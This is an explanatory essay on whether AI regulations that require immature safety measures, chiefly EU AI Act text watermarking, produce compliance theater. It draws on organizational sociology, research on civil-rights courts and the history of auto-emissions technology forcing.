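# Compliance theater when regulation requires AI safety measures that do not yet work reliably

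## What it means to require a safety measure that does not yet work

Some AI laws require safety measures that nobody has yet shown to work reliably. Since August 2026, for example, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply text-generating systems to make the output detectable as machine-written. The requirement has applied since December to systems already on the market. Other rules call for companies to filter harmful content or explain automated decisions. Critics say that such rules produce compliance theater, in which companies appear to comply but do little to improve safety. Supporters reply that companies develop difficult safety technology only when a law makes them.

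Suppose a contributor drafts a 120-word paragraph with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reworks it by hand, and sends it to a newspaper editor. Claude's text carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in its word choices that a detector with a secret key can test for. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act and that detection works poorly on small samples. The editor, whose newspaper is eligible to use the detector, runs the paragraph through it and finds no mark. This is weak evidence that Claude wasn't involved, because a passage may be too short or too heavily edited to give a reliable signal, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, since Claude can leave a mark on human writing that it only proofread or translated.

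Nobody in this story has broken the law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance, exempts very short text from watermarking. The law firm commentary *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (Freshfields, 2026) puts the cutoff at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the editor's paragraph is probably shorter than that. Yet according to the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, the duty is meant to enable people to distinguish AI-generated content from other content, which the editor still cannot do.

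### Compliance theater and its neighbors

Compliance theater is visible activity that satisfies a rule, or appears to, while doing little to achieve the rule's purpose. The phrase comes from cybersecurity, where, according to the International Compliance Association's *The theatre of compliance*, professionals took it up nearly two decades ago after noticing that firms could be certified under the information-security standard ISO 27001, pass their audits and still suffer breaches. The firms had adjusted their processes to the controls an auditor could see.

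Scholars more often use the term "symbolic compliance", which means adopting policies, tools or documents that signal obedience, whatever their effect. It overlaps with theater largely but not completely. If a company sets up an ethics board purely to please a regulator and the board turns out to do some good, that is symbolic compliance but not theater. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) calls symbolic compliance a documented pattern across regulated industries, citing the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American civil-rights law. It argues that AI watermarking risks becoming another example.

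Open violation is easy to recognize. A provider (the AI Act's word for a company that supplies an AI system) that ships unmarked text and offers no detector has plainly not met the law's requirements. Evasion is harder to detect. Nemecek and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years until a third party ran independent tests on the road. Volkswagen could have met the rule by paying for cleaner exhaust, but it evaded the rule instead. When a safety measure is immature, a company may be unable to comply, and a serious effort may achieve little more than a token one.

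It is harder to tell whether a measure is compliance theater when it partly works and the company is open about its limits. Anthropic's watermark stays in text when it is copied and may survive some editing, and the company publishes a list of the situations in which it fails. Publishing the list is evidence that the company isn't pretending the watermark is reliable. How much the watermark serves the law's purpose still depends on how much of the text people want to check is short, reworked or mixed with other writing.

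A firm's motives are a poor guide to whether its compliance is theater. In *Faking It or Muddling Through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms facing identical pressures let policy and practice diverge in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm left its response to local units, the gap could be deliberate or unintended. An accusation of theater therefore needs evidence about what a measure achieves, and evidence that somebody was faking is neither necessary nor sufficient.

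### Decoupling

Researchers who study organizations use the word decoupling for a gap between an organization's formal commitments and what it does or achieves. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, a firm adopts a measure on paper but does not carry it out. For example, a provider announces a watermark but leaves it switched off in half its products. In means–ends decoupling, the firm carries out the measure, but the measure does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell consider this second form more common and more consequential, and think the usual definition of decoupling obscured it. They expect it to lead organizations to build ever more complex internal structures as they try to monitor activities whose results are unclear, to reform themselves perpetually, and often to divert resources from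 their core goals.

Means–ends decoupling describes immature measures well. In the editor's case, the provider applied the watermark, opened a detector to newspapers and signed the code. An inspector would find no gap between policy and practice, but the editor still would not know whether the material was AI-generated.

*Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that stricter enforcement can make matters worse. Wijen calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what firms do, tracing causes and effects, and measuring results. Rule makers in such fields worry about purely symbolic adoption, so they write concrete and uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". Firms then comply more faithfully. But problems with complex causes that vary from place to place require judgment and adaptation, which rigid rules suppress. As a result,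 firms can follow the rules more closely while doing less to achieve the rules' goals.

Wijen illustrates the argument with voluntary sustainability labels for products such as timber, fish and coffee. Studies of these labels have variously reported a benefit, a modest benefit, no effect, or harm. The argument is theoretical, and these mixed results are consistent with it but do not confirm it. If it holds for AI, a law prescribing one watermarking technique would get that technique installed everywhere and discourage the search for a better one. The drafters of the EU code seem to have recognized this danger, since signatories may use alternative techniques if they can prove that these perform at least as well.

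In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but staff still lack training, organizational support and tools suited to their products. They urge regulators to favor substantive accountability over procedural compliance. However, 106 of the studies relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the studies can show that these practices are spreading but provide little evidence of how well they work.

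### Kinds of technical immaturity

A measure is technically immature when nobody has yet shown that it achieves its aim, at tolerable error rates, in the conditions where the law requires it. The errors may be false positives, where a detector or filter flags something it should not, or false negatives, where it misses something it should flag. Measures can be immature for quite different reasons.

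Sometimes a law asks for something nobody knows how to do. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, asks for a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that no watermark can withstand an adversary with unlimited resources, so a watermark cannot be permanent in the strict sense. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a further problem with text. A mark that survives heavy editing makes forgery easier, because a third party can rewrite the content while keeping the mark and so make malicious text appear to come from the provider. Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that records how the file was made, resists forgery but is easy to remove. Combining the two does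 not solve the problem, since a forger can remove the note and then alter the watermarked text. Puccetti nonetheless considers current techniques promising, and close to meeting most of the legal requirements when each is taken separately.

Other methods work in controlled conditions and fail in ordinary use. Nemecek and colleagues generated five texts with an open Google model and SynthID-Text, the Google watermark on which Anthropic based its own. The detector found the watermark in four of the five. The team then had another AI model paraphrase and summarize each text, and the detector found the watermark in none of the ten reworded versions. Five texts are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the scores were close together (one paraphrase scored 0.518, just below the 0.52 threshold), but the drop in detection after rewording matches the limits that Anthropic itself describes.

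Even when a method works, there may be no agreed way to measure how well. In the same set of tests, watermarks for images and video did much better. They were detectable in all ten originals and in 19 of 20 versions altered by compression, added noise or a change of playback speed. But Meta, which developed both watermarks, publishes no detection threshold for them, so the researchers had to derive one. Researchers have benchmarks for image watermarks, but no common standard yet specifies which alterations a mark must survive or how often. Until recognized benchmarks appear, the EU code lets signatories rely on documented internal testing, which the authorities may review. Two companies can therefore both report success after running different tests.

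Finally, some methods work only if other companies cooperate. Anthropic's key can reveal only Claude's involvement in a text, so the editor with the doubtful paragraph would have to try every provider's detector. Puccetti concludes that no method of marking text can be interoperable unless providers agree with one another and with regulators. According to Freshfields, the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance through a common access point or a consortium-run detector. Signed metadata also requires cooperation from whoever handles the file, because uploading or re-encoding the file can strip the metadata.

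These differences affect what a mandate can achieve. A law can require competitors to cooperate when none would act alone, and it can appoint a body to choose a test. It may also prompt research into more robust methods, though that research may fail. If a measure has been proved impossible, a law can only require something weaker. Text watermarking has problems of all these kinds, which is partly why people who look at the same technology disagree about whether it is ready.

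### How a law can word the demand

Legislators can impose an unconditional duty, add a feasibility clause, or leave the content of the duty to later standards. Article 50(2) of the AI Act combines elements of all three.

Its opening sentence makes no allowance for technical difficulty. Providers "shall ensure" that whatever their systems generate carries a mark that software can read, and that others can detect it as artificial. The Commission's guidelines treat marking and detection as separate elements, so a provider that marks its output without making a means of detection available does not comply. An unqualified duty has the advantage that a regulator can check whether the mark and the detector are there. But when the measure is immature, a company can provide both more easily than it can make them work reliably, and a regulator who checks only that they are there will get little more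 than that.

The next sentence requires marks and detectors to be robust, reliable, effective and interoperable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. California's law contains a similar feasibility clause. Such clauses spare companies impossible demands, but they also shift the dispute to what is feasible, which companies usually know more about than the regulator does. Nemecek and colleagues object that, without a shared measure of robustness, a firm can install a weak watermark and claim to have met the law's wording. The firm may even be right if nothing stronger was feasible, in which case it has fully complied with the law even though the watermark works poorly.

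The feasibility clause in Article 50(2) also mentions technical standards, which may come to reflect the state of the art. Leaving the substance to standards is normal practice. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the US Clean Air Act sets no pollutant levels and directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set them, and that the Americans with Disabilities Act names no web standard, although its implementing rules require one. Under the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards, and the law presumes that systems meeting them comply. For watermarking, however, neither the Act, the Commission nor the standards bodies have yet set a numerical threshold for robustness. California has moved the start of its law to line up with the EU's, so both jurisdictions are waiting for that threshold.

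The voluntary code fills the gap for now. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, although following them is not conclusive evidence.

### Three views of early mandates

Opponents of early mandates expect companies to supply only the visible part of a measure, and they think the appearance of a solution weakens the demand for a real one. Supporters believe that early mandates speed up the technology's development. They favor technology-forcing rules, which deliberately require companies to do more by a set date than current technology allows. They think companies otherwise invest too little in safety methods, because no customer or regulator insists on them.

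Others would make the duty's start, scope or strictness depend on what a method can demonstrably do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only when AI tools can automate compliance with it. These triggers concern the burden of complying, but a similar trigger could delay a duty to mark AI-generated content until a watermark had passed an accuracy test.

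Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is how immature the measures are. A technology-forcing rule looks sensible where a method lacks only cooperation or an agreed test, but much less so where nobody knows a method. A second question is how firms respond, especially whether those that start with a token effort later improve it. A third is whether symbolic compliance holds back real progress, since a weak watermark could be a harmless formality or even a first step toward a better one. Conditional duties also depend on whether anyone can test performance in a way that regulators and companies both accept, because, as Nemecek and colleagues observe, a rule cannot refer to a benchmark that does not exist.

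## The case against early mandates

Critics of early mandates mostly accept the aims of the laws they criticize. Their objection is to what happens in the years before a working method arrives. The argument has five premises:

1. A company cannot deliver what no existing method delivers.
2. The law still requires the company to prove that it complies.
3. The company therefore proves activity, such as an installed tool or a written policy, and not results.
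4. Regulators and courts come to accept the activity as compliance.
5. The company then has less reason to look for a method that works.

If all five claims are true, a mandate can be worse than admitting that nobody knows how to do the job, because the problem remains and fewer people are working on it. Support for the claims is uneven. The claim that companies cannot do the impossible is close to a truism, and sociologists have good evidence that American courts accepted activity as compliance in one field of law. The claim that effort then falls matters most to the conclusion and has the least evidence.

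### Impossible demands and the duty to prove compliance

Whether a watermark can be detected depends on what happens to the text after it is generated. In a much larger trial than the one with five texts, Nemecek and colleagues had an open Google model complete 500 prompts with the SynthID-Text watermark switched on. They set the detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts, and it recognized 86.6% of the marked ones. For half of the prompts, they then had Qwen, another company's model, paraphrase each text while keeping its order, content and length. Detection on that half fell from 82% to 7%, or to 5% when Qwen added its own watermark, which its detector found only about 40% of the time. A single paraphrase by a model that adds no watermark can therefore make the original watermark undetectable, and the company that produced the original text cannot prevent this.

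The best reply is that few laws require the impossible. Most watermarked text in this experiment was detectable until somebody reworded it, image and video watermarks survived routine alterations, and the AI Act requires robustness only as far as it is technically feasible. A company can comply by doing the best that anyone currently can. This is a good reply, but the standard is so vague that it leaves companies room to decide for themselves what counts as compliance.

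Companies must prove compliance even when the standard is vague. A signatory to the EU code has to document its internal testing, although nobody has settled what the tests should show. A defender of early mandates can argue that this proof may include bad results. A company could report that its watermark survives 7% of paraphrases, and a regulator could accept that figure as an honest account of the state of the art. The law would then give the public information it lacked. But a company that volunteers a low figure risks looking worse than competitors that publish nothing or choose an easier test, so companies probably won't be this candid unless they all have to take the same test.

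### Why companies show activity

The idea that organizations adopt structures for show has a long history in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organizations set up departments, policies and programs because law, the professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to do things, and not, as older theories held, because they coordinate work efficiently. They called such beliefs about the proper way to do things "myths" because people take them for granted, whether or not they are true. An organization that conforms gains legitimacy, and with it money, support and a better chance of survival, even if the structures achieve little. A No Smoking sign, one of their examples, protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

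Conforming often conflicts with working efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argue that if managers checked closely whether each structure did its job, they would only create a public record of inefficiency. So organizations decouple the structures from the work and avoid evaluating either. They replace goals about outcomes with goals about categories, and data on performance disappears. For example, hospitals aim to treat patients instead of curing them, and schools aim to produce students instead of learning. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments go along with this because they find it easier and more stable to take credentials at face value than to inspect. Meyer and Rowan call this a logic of confidence and good faith. They do not regard it as fraud, and they note that people inside the organization may work hard to make things turn out well.

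Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations behave this way to different degrees. Where customers can easily judge the product, efficiency tends to decide which organizations survive. Ceremony is more common where methods vary and results are hard to judge, as in schools. Immature AI safety measures resemble schooling in this respect. A newspaper editor can see that a provider offers a detector but cannot easily find out how many machine-written texts it misses.

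Companies also have commercial reasons not to make their watermarks strong and open to inspection. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company gets credit for announcing a watermark whether or not it discloses enough for anyone to check it. Outsiders can use an open detector to learn how to remove or forge the mark, while a restricted detector requires secure systems for managing keys and access. A company that moves first may lose users to competitors whose output is unmarked. Political changes can also make the investment worthless. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration revoked the executive order in which President Biden had called for watermarking tools.

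These incentives make token effort likely, but compliance work can still produce results. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether ceremonial structures are bad for society overall, and allowed that binding people to act in good faith might make organizations more effective in the long run. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) summarizes a 2006 study of American workplaces by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little for women and minorities. Agreements that set hiring and promotion targets, and held the employer to them, did increase their numbers in management. These agreements differed from the other measures in that somebody checked a result. A mandate for an immature AI measure could do the same by setting a target for error rates, provided that a credible test exists.

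### How activity becomes compliance

The theory behind the fourth premise comes from Lauren Edelman's work on civil-rights law. The statutes of the 1960s prohibited discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to set up to comply. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) statistically modeled when 52 organizations adopted personnel practices such as grievance procedures. It found that the new laws threatened the legitimacy of arbitrary management, and that employers responded by extending due process to their staff. Anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and formal complaint procedures spread from firm to firm.

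Edelman later argued that this response changed the law itself. As the structures became common, personnel managers and lawyers came to equate them with compliance. Lawyers assured employers that the structures would protect them, then made the same argument in court. Many judges had previously led organizations or represented large ones, and they found the argument natural. None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate.

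*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The legal database Westlaw held 34,578 relevant opinions from district courts and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. The researchers sorted each set by date and took every fiftieth case, replacing any that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read the opinions and recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of workplace structure, from harassment policies to employee handbooks.

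The researchers counted an opinion as deferential if the judge treated a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it was any good. Some judges never raised the question. Others called a structure adequate while reciting facts that showed it was not, or acknowledged its defects and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee who alleged harassment by her supervisor pointed out that the company's policy required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not protect her against retaliation. The court said that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

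Deference grew over time. In the district courts, judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of opinions. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

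Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study case outcomes. Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything, after the researchers controlled for the type of case, the parties and the judge's findings about other structures. This drop was almost as large as the one associated with a structure that a judge examined and found adequate. Judges also deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and found adequate.

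Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from written opinions whether a judge had already decided for the employer and cited a policy merely to justify the ruling. Two of their checks make such after-the-fact justification less likely to be the whole explanation. The pattern persisted when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also persisted in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favor. The study therefore gives good evidence that courts more often accepted structures without examining them as those structures spread, but weaker evidence that the structures caused employers to win.

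Edelman's critics and successors have asked how far the theory extends. Stryker argues in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) that translating legal duties into management practice does not always harm equality, although it typically does under market pressures. Albiston, in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), considers it an open question under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

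The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Drawing on research among privacy professionals, lawyers and vendors of compliance software, he argued that training sessions, audits and paper trails were standing in for real protection of people's data. Vendors turn broad legal duties into features a client can buy, and so help decide what the law means in practice. Privacy rules resemble AI rules in that they give technology companies open-ended duties and leave them to document their own compliance. Waldman's evidence explains how these symbols of compliance gain acceptance, but it does not measure how much privacy people would have had under a different law.

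The fourth premise is weaker for watermarks than for workplace discrimination. A judge cannot observe an employer's intent, but a regulator can reword a thousand watermarked texts and count how many the detector still recognizes. Nemecek and colleagues themselves say that watermarking makes symbolic compliance testable, because the mandates specify something measurable. Edelman's findings imply that regulators will most readily accept the appearance of compliance when they cannot measure actual compliance or do not try. The premise is therefore more convincing for explanations of automated decisions, where people disagree about what a good explanation is. It will still hold for watermarks if regulators have the power to test them but rely on companies' own documents.

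### Whether the incentive to improve falls

A company that can satisfy the law with a weak measure has no legal reason to pay for a strong one. Krieger and colleagues describe how this can become self-reinforcing. Each time a published opinion reports a win for an employer with an unexamined policy, other employers become more confident that such policies will protect them, whether the policy caused the victory or the judge merely mentioned it afterwards.

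The mechanism is plausible, but neither court study measured what employers did next or included a comparison group of employers who faced no law. That comparison matters most because an incentive can weaken only if it already existed. OpenAI developed a text watermark years ago and reportedly withheld it partly because it expected a backlash from users. It released one in 2026, limited to the EU unless a customer opts in. The commercial incentive to watermark text without a mandate therefore seems to have been weak, so accepting a mediocre watermark may not have reduced it much.

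Opponents have a better argument if they don't rely on companies' incentives alone, because a weak measure can also mislead the people it is supposed to help. Nemecek and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made readers more inclined to believe false headlines without a warning. Similarly, readers who learn that AI text carries a mark may trust unmarked text too much. This harm would occur even if companies kept improving their methods, and it would be worst while most machine-written text still escaped detection. Whether symbolic compliance displaces progress is a separate empirical question that the history of civil-rights law does not settle.

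### Stricter rules or no rule yet

Two critiques of watermarking mandates share similar doubts about the technology but give opposite advice. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the law should demand more. They argue that policymakers wrongly assume that a law can require robustness without defining it, that watermarks will let outsiders detect AI content independently, and that companies will voluntarily adopt practices that serve public goals.

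Nemecek and colleagues propose a three-layer system for testing watermarks. Standards bodies would first combine existing academic tests into a common suite. Independent auditors would then run the tests without access to a company's secret keys, and regulators would attach consequences to the results. Every provider would have to submit its watermark for testing and publish the scores. For sensitive uses such as elections and education, a detector would have to find at least 90% of marked items after alteration while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of unmarked ones. For the most critical uses, the thresholds would be 95% and 0.1%. Nemecek and colleagues think the standards work could be done within a year and enforcement in high-risk areas would take two to four years.

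The proposal's main difficulty is its strictness. In the paper's own experiment, SynthID-Text recognized 86.6% of unaltered texts, so it would have missed the 90% threshold even before the paraphrasing began. The paper acknowledges other drawbacks, including a burden on small developers and the risk that governments could use durable watermarks to trace individual writers. The proposal would limit the second risk by certifying only watermarks that identify the model or provider and not the user.

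In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue that the EU acted too soon. They say the properties the Act requires conflict with one another. Making a watermark more robust usually means changing the content more noticeably, which lowers its quality. Developers are also still trying out different systems, which makes interoperability harder. An unnamed Commission official had told a reporter that lawmakers expected the technology to mature. Lisinska and Castro reply that it might be a dead end, and that enforcing the rule in the meantime could confuse consumers and draw effort away from better ways of tracing content.

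They would therefore not require watermarking for a given type of media until the technology is "provably secure and robust". This allows for a later mandate, but the condition is strict. Read literally, it would permanently rule out a mandate for every type of media, because no watermark is secure against an adversary with unlimited resources. A more generous reading would need a threshold for ordinary use, which Nemecek and colleagues try to supply.

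Current text watermarks would fail the test in either critique, so the two agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nemecek and colleagues would make companies publish the failure and keep the watermark out of sensitive settings, so that companies remain under legal pressure to develop something better. Lisinska and Castro would lift the obligation. The argument from compliance theater supports lifting it only if the fifth premise is true and regulators cannot prevent the problem by testing. If testing can prevent it, the argument favors stricter rules.

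### What the argument predicts

If the opponents are right, companies subject to the EU rule will report that they mark their output but will rarely publish how often the marks survive editing. Regulators will penalize missing watermarks but not ineffective ones. Detection of reworded text will improve no faster after August 2026 than it would have without the rule. Compliance theater should also be most common where outsiders have the most trouble checking results, so it should be more common in explanations of automated decisions than in image watermarking.

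The case against early mandates would be weaker if a company published poor results on a test it did not choose, or spent money to exceed what the regulator accepts. It would also be weaker if an authority reran a company's tests and rejected a watermark that was present but did not work. The strongest evidence against it would be a method that improved markedly under a mandate while similar methods not covered by the mandate did not improve.

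Companies' reports and detection rates can provide evidence on some of these predictions within a year or two. Evidence from the courts will be slower, since in the American study deference first appeared in the appeals opinions sixteen years after the Civil Rights Act. If European judges scrutinize watermarks closely in the first few cases, that will be weak evidence of what they will accept once every provider has one.

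## The case for early mandates

Supporters of early mandates argue that legally requiring immature technology does not weaken the incentive to improve it. Their main evidence is the catalytic converter, a device that removes pollutants from car exhaust. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90%. No new car sold in the United States had a converter in 1974, but about four in five did in 1975.

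Definitions of a technology-forcing rule differ over how much of the technology must already exist. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes a standard that existing technology cannot meet. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) uses a narrower definition, in which the technology has worked in an experiment or pilot but is not yet ready for wide commercial use. Under this definition, the regulator also lets companies choose the method. A duty to watermark unedited text would fit the narrower definition, but a duty to make the watermark survive any paraphrase would not, because nobody has managed that even in a pilot.

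### Why companies wait

A low-pollution car benefits everyone who breathes the city's air, so its buyer gets very little of the total benefit. In 1970 Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that individual buyers would not spend more on cleaner cars and that government therefore had to shape the market, as Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. Similarly, text watermarks help editors and teachers, but the customer who pays for the text may prefer it unmarked.

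Companies also know more than regulators about what they could build and what it would cost. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, reviews the research on environmental rules and calls this knowledge a strategic advantage for industry. To judge whether a standard is feasible, regulators have to rely heavily on the companies that would pay to meet it.

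In the 1960s, California required carmakers to install a pollution control only after the state had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost. It insisted on two so that the first inventor would not gain a monopoly. According to Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, waiting for proof in this way gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress. In March 1964 they said they could not meet a new exhaust standard until 1967. Three months later the state certified four devices from independent firms, which brought the standard into force for 1966. In August the carmakers announced that their own engine modifications would be ready for 1966, and they used none of the four devices. Many of the independent developers left the business.

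In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers for conspiring to suppress competition in pollution controls. The case was settled that year, so no court ruled on the charge. Miller and Solomon worked for an association of state air-quality agencies and favor technology forcing, but their possible bias does not easily explain the sequence of events in 1964. Once the carmakers could no longer gain by waiting, they moved up their estimate of what was possible by a year. Lisinska and Castro's proposal to wait for proof that watermarks work could give AI companies the same incentive to delay, because they would be in the best position to supply the proof and would take on a new duty by supplying it.

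### The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970

The Clean Air Act has the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set pollution limits for outdoor air, but in 1970 Congress itself set the emission cuts for cars. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had to fall by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. The EPA translated this into per-mile limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (a car with no controls emitted about 8.7), 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide (about 87) and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides (about 3.5). Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that industries might be asked to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

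Congress also let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that the technology was not available, if the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise, and if the public interest required a suspension. Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester applied for suspensions in the spring of 1972. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives had warned that the cuts "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

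Manufacturers and their suppliers had tested 500 cars, according to evidence the D.C. Circuit later reviewed in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Only one car met both 1975 limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles for which the limits applied. The Academy reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was not available, although it thought the larger companies might succeed if drivers could replace worn catalysts and buy fuel with very little lead.

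The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the suspension. He predicted a car's emissions after 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's cars the factor was about 0.8, which implied that they would become cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass under the first factor, with a predicted 0.24 grams, but fail under the second, with 0.75. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising kind of catalyst, so the EPA calculated how GM's engines would perform with catalysts that had mostly been run on Fords.

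In February 1973 the court sent the decision back. It agreed that a regulator may count on future progress, but it required a reliable method of prediction. It also reasoned that an unnecessary one-year delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already had substantial controls, while wrongly refusing a delay could cost jobs or force the government to relax the limits at the last minute. The judges worried that late relaxation would punish the technological leader. If Ford equipped its factories for the strict limits and General Motors could not meet them, the government would probably lower the standard for everyone, leaving Ford with cars that cost more and drove worse than necessary.

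Ruckelshaus granted the suspension that April but set interim limits. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) gives these as 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide for most of the country, and 0.9 and 9 for California, which bought about a tenth of new American cars. He expected the California limits to put catalysts on every new car there, so that manufacturers would learn to mass-produce them before they had to do so everywhere. He thought most models elsewhere could meet the limits without catalysts, but carmakers installed them on 81% of new cars nationwide in 1975. By an estimate in the Congressional Record, the 1975 cars achieved 83% of the final goal.

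Meeting the rest of the goal took much longer. Congress postponed the limits in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams to 1 gram. According to the EPA timeline *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981. By then most had three-way catalysts, which remove all three pollutants. Congress later ordered a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides, which restored the original limit in 1994. Even so, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new cars now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than in 1967, when federal standards began.

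*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) examined whether the law caused the inventions. It identified 2,098 successful US patent applications for car emission controls filed between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then rose again. The study measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of control equipment per car. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two strictest laws. In 1978–81, after Congress had granted its delays, the relationship was weakly negative.

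Carmakers and their suppliers both followed this pattern. It held after the researchers controlled for car patents in general, so a boom in all automotive research is unlikely to explain it. This is better evidence about incentives than anything in the court studies of workplace discrimination, but it is not proof, because there was no comparison group of carmakers free of the rules and patents do not measure cleaner air. The researchers also could not tell whether pollution research had displaced other research. Patenting may have dropped after the delays because companies reduced their efforts when Congress relaxed the rules, or because they had already invented the three-way catalyst and had less left to patent.

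### Two more deadlines that slipped

In 1990 California adopted a more ambitious rule. It required zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-electric cars, to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. (Miller and Solomon date the 10% quota to 2000.) In 1996 the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and it later let carmakers meet much of the remaining quota with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids together did not pass 10% of California's new-car sales until about 2021.

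Hart calls the quota overreach because carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. He says it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. Miller and Solomon reply that it produced rapid advances in electric-vehicle technology and helped bring hybrids to market sooner. The quota may well have helped research, but it did not produce the cars by the deadline. It also shows that not every industry objection is a bluff. Carmakers had exaggerated the difficulty in 1964, but in the 1990s they were largely right about the cost of batteries.

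The other case is positive train control, which automatically stops a train before a collision or slows it when it is going too fast. In October 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required railroads to install it by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. Much of the technology already existed, but one railroad's trains often run on another's tracks, so about forty railroads needed systems that worked together. They also needed radio spectrum and thousands of antennas. When they were not ready in 2015, railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals to avoid breaking the law. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that reached certain milestones. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in December 2020 that the system was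 running on all the required lines.

| Requirement | Original date | Date met |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons cut by 90% | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide cut by 90% | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides at 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | 1994 |
| Zero-emission vehicles at 10% of California sales | 2003 | About 2021, counting plug-in hybrids |
| Automatic train stopping on required lines | End of 2015 | End of 2020 |

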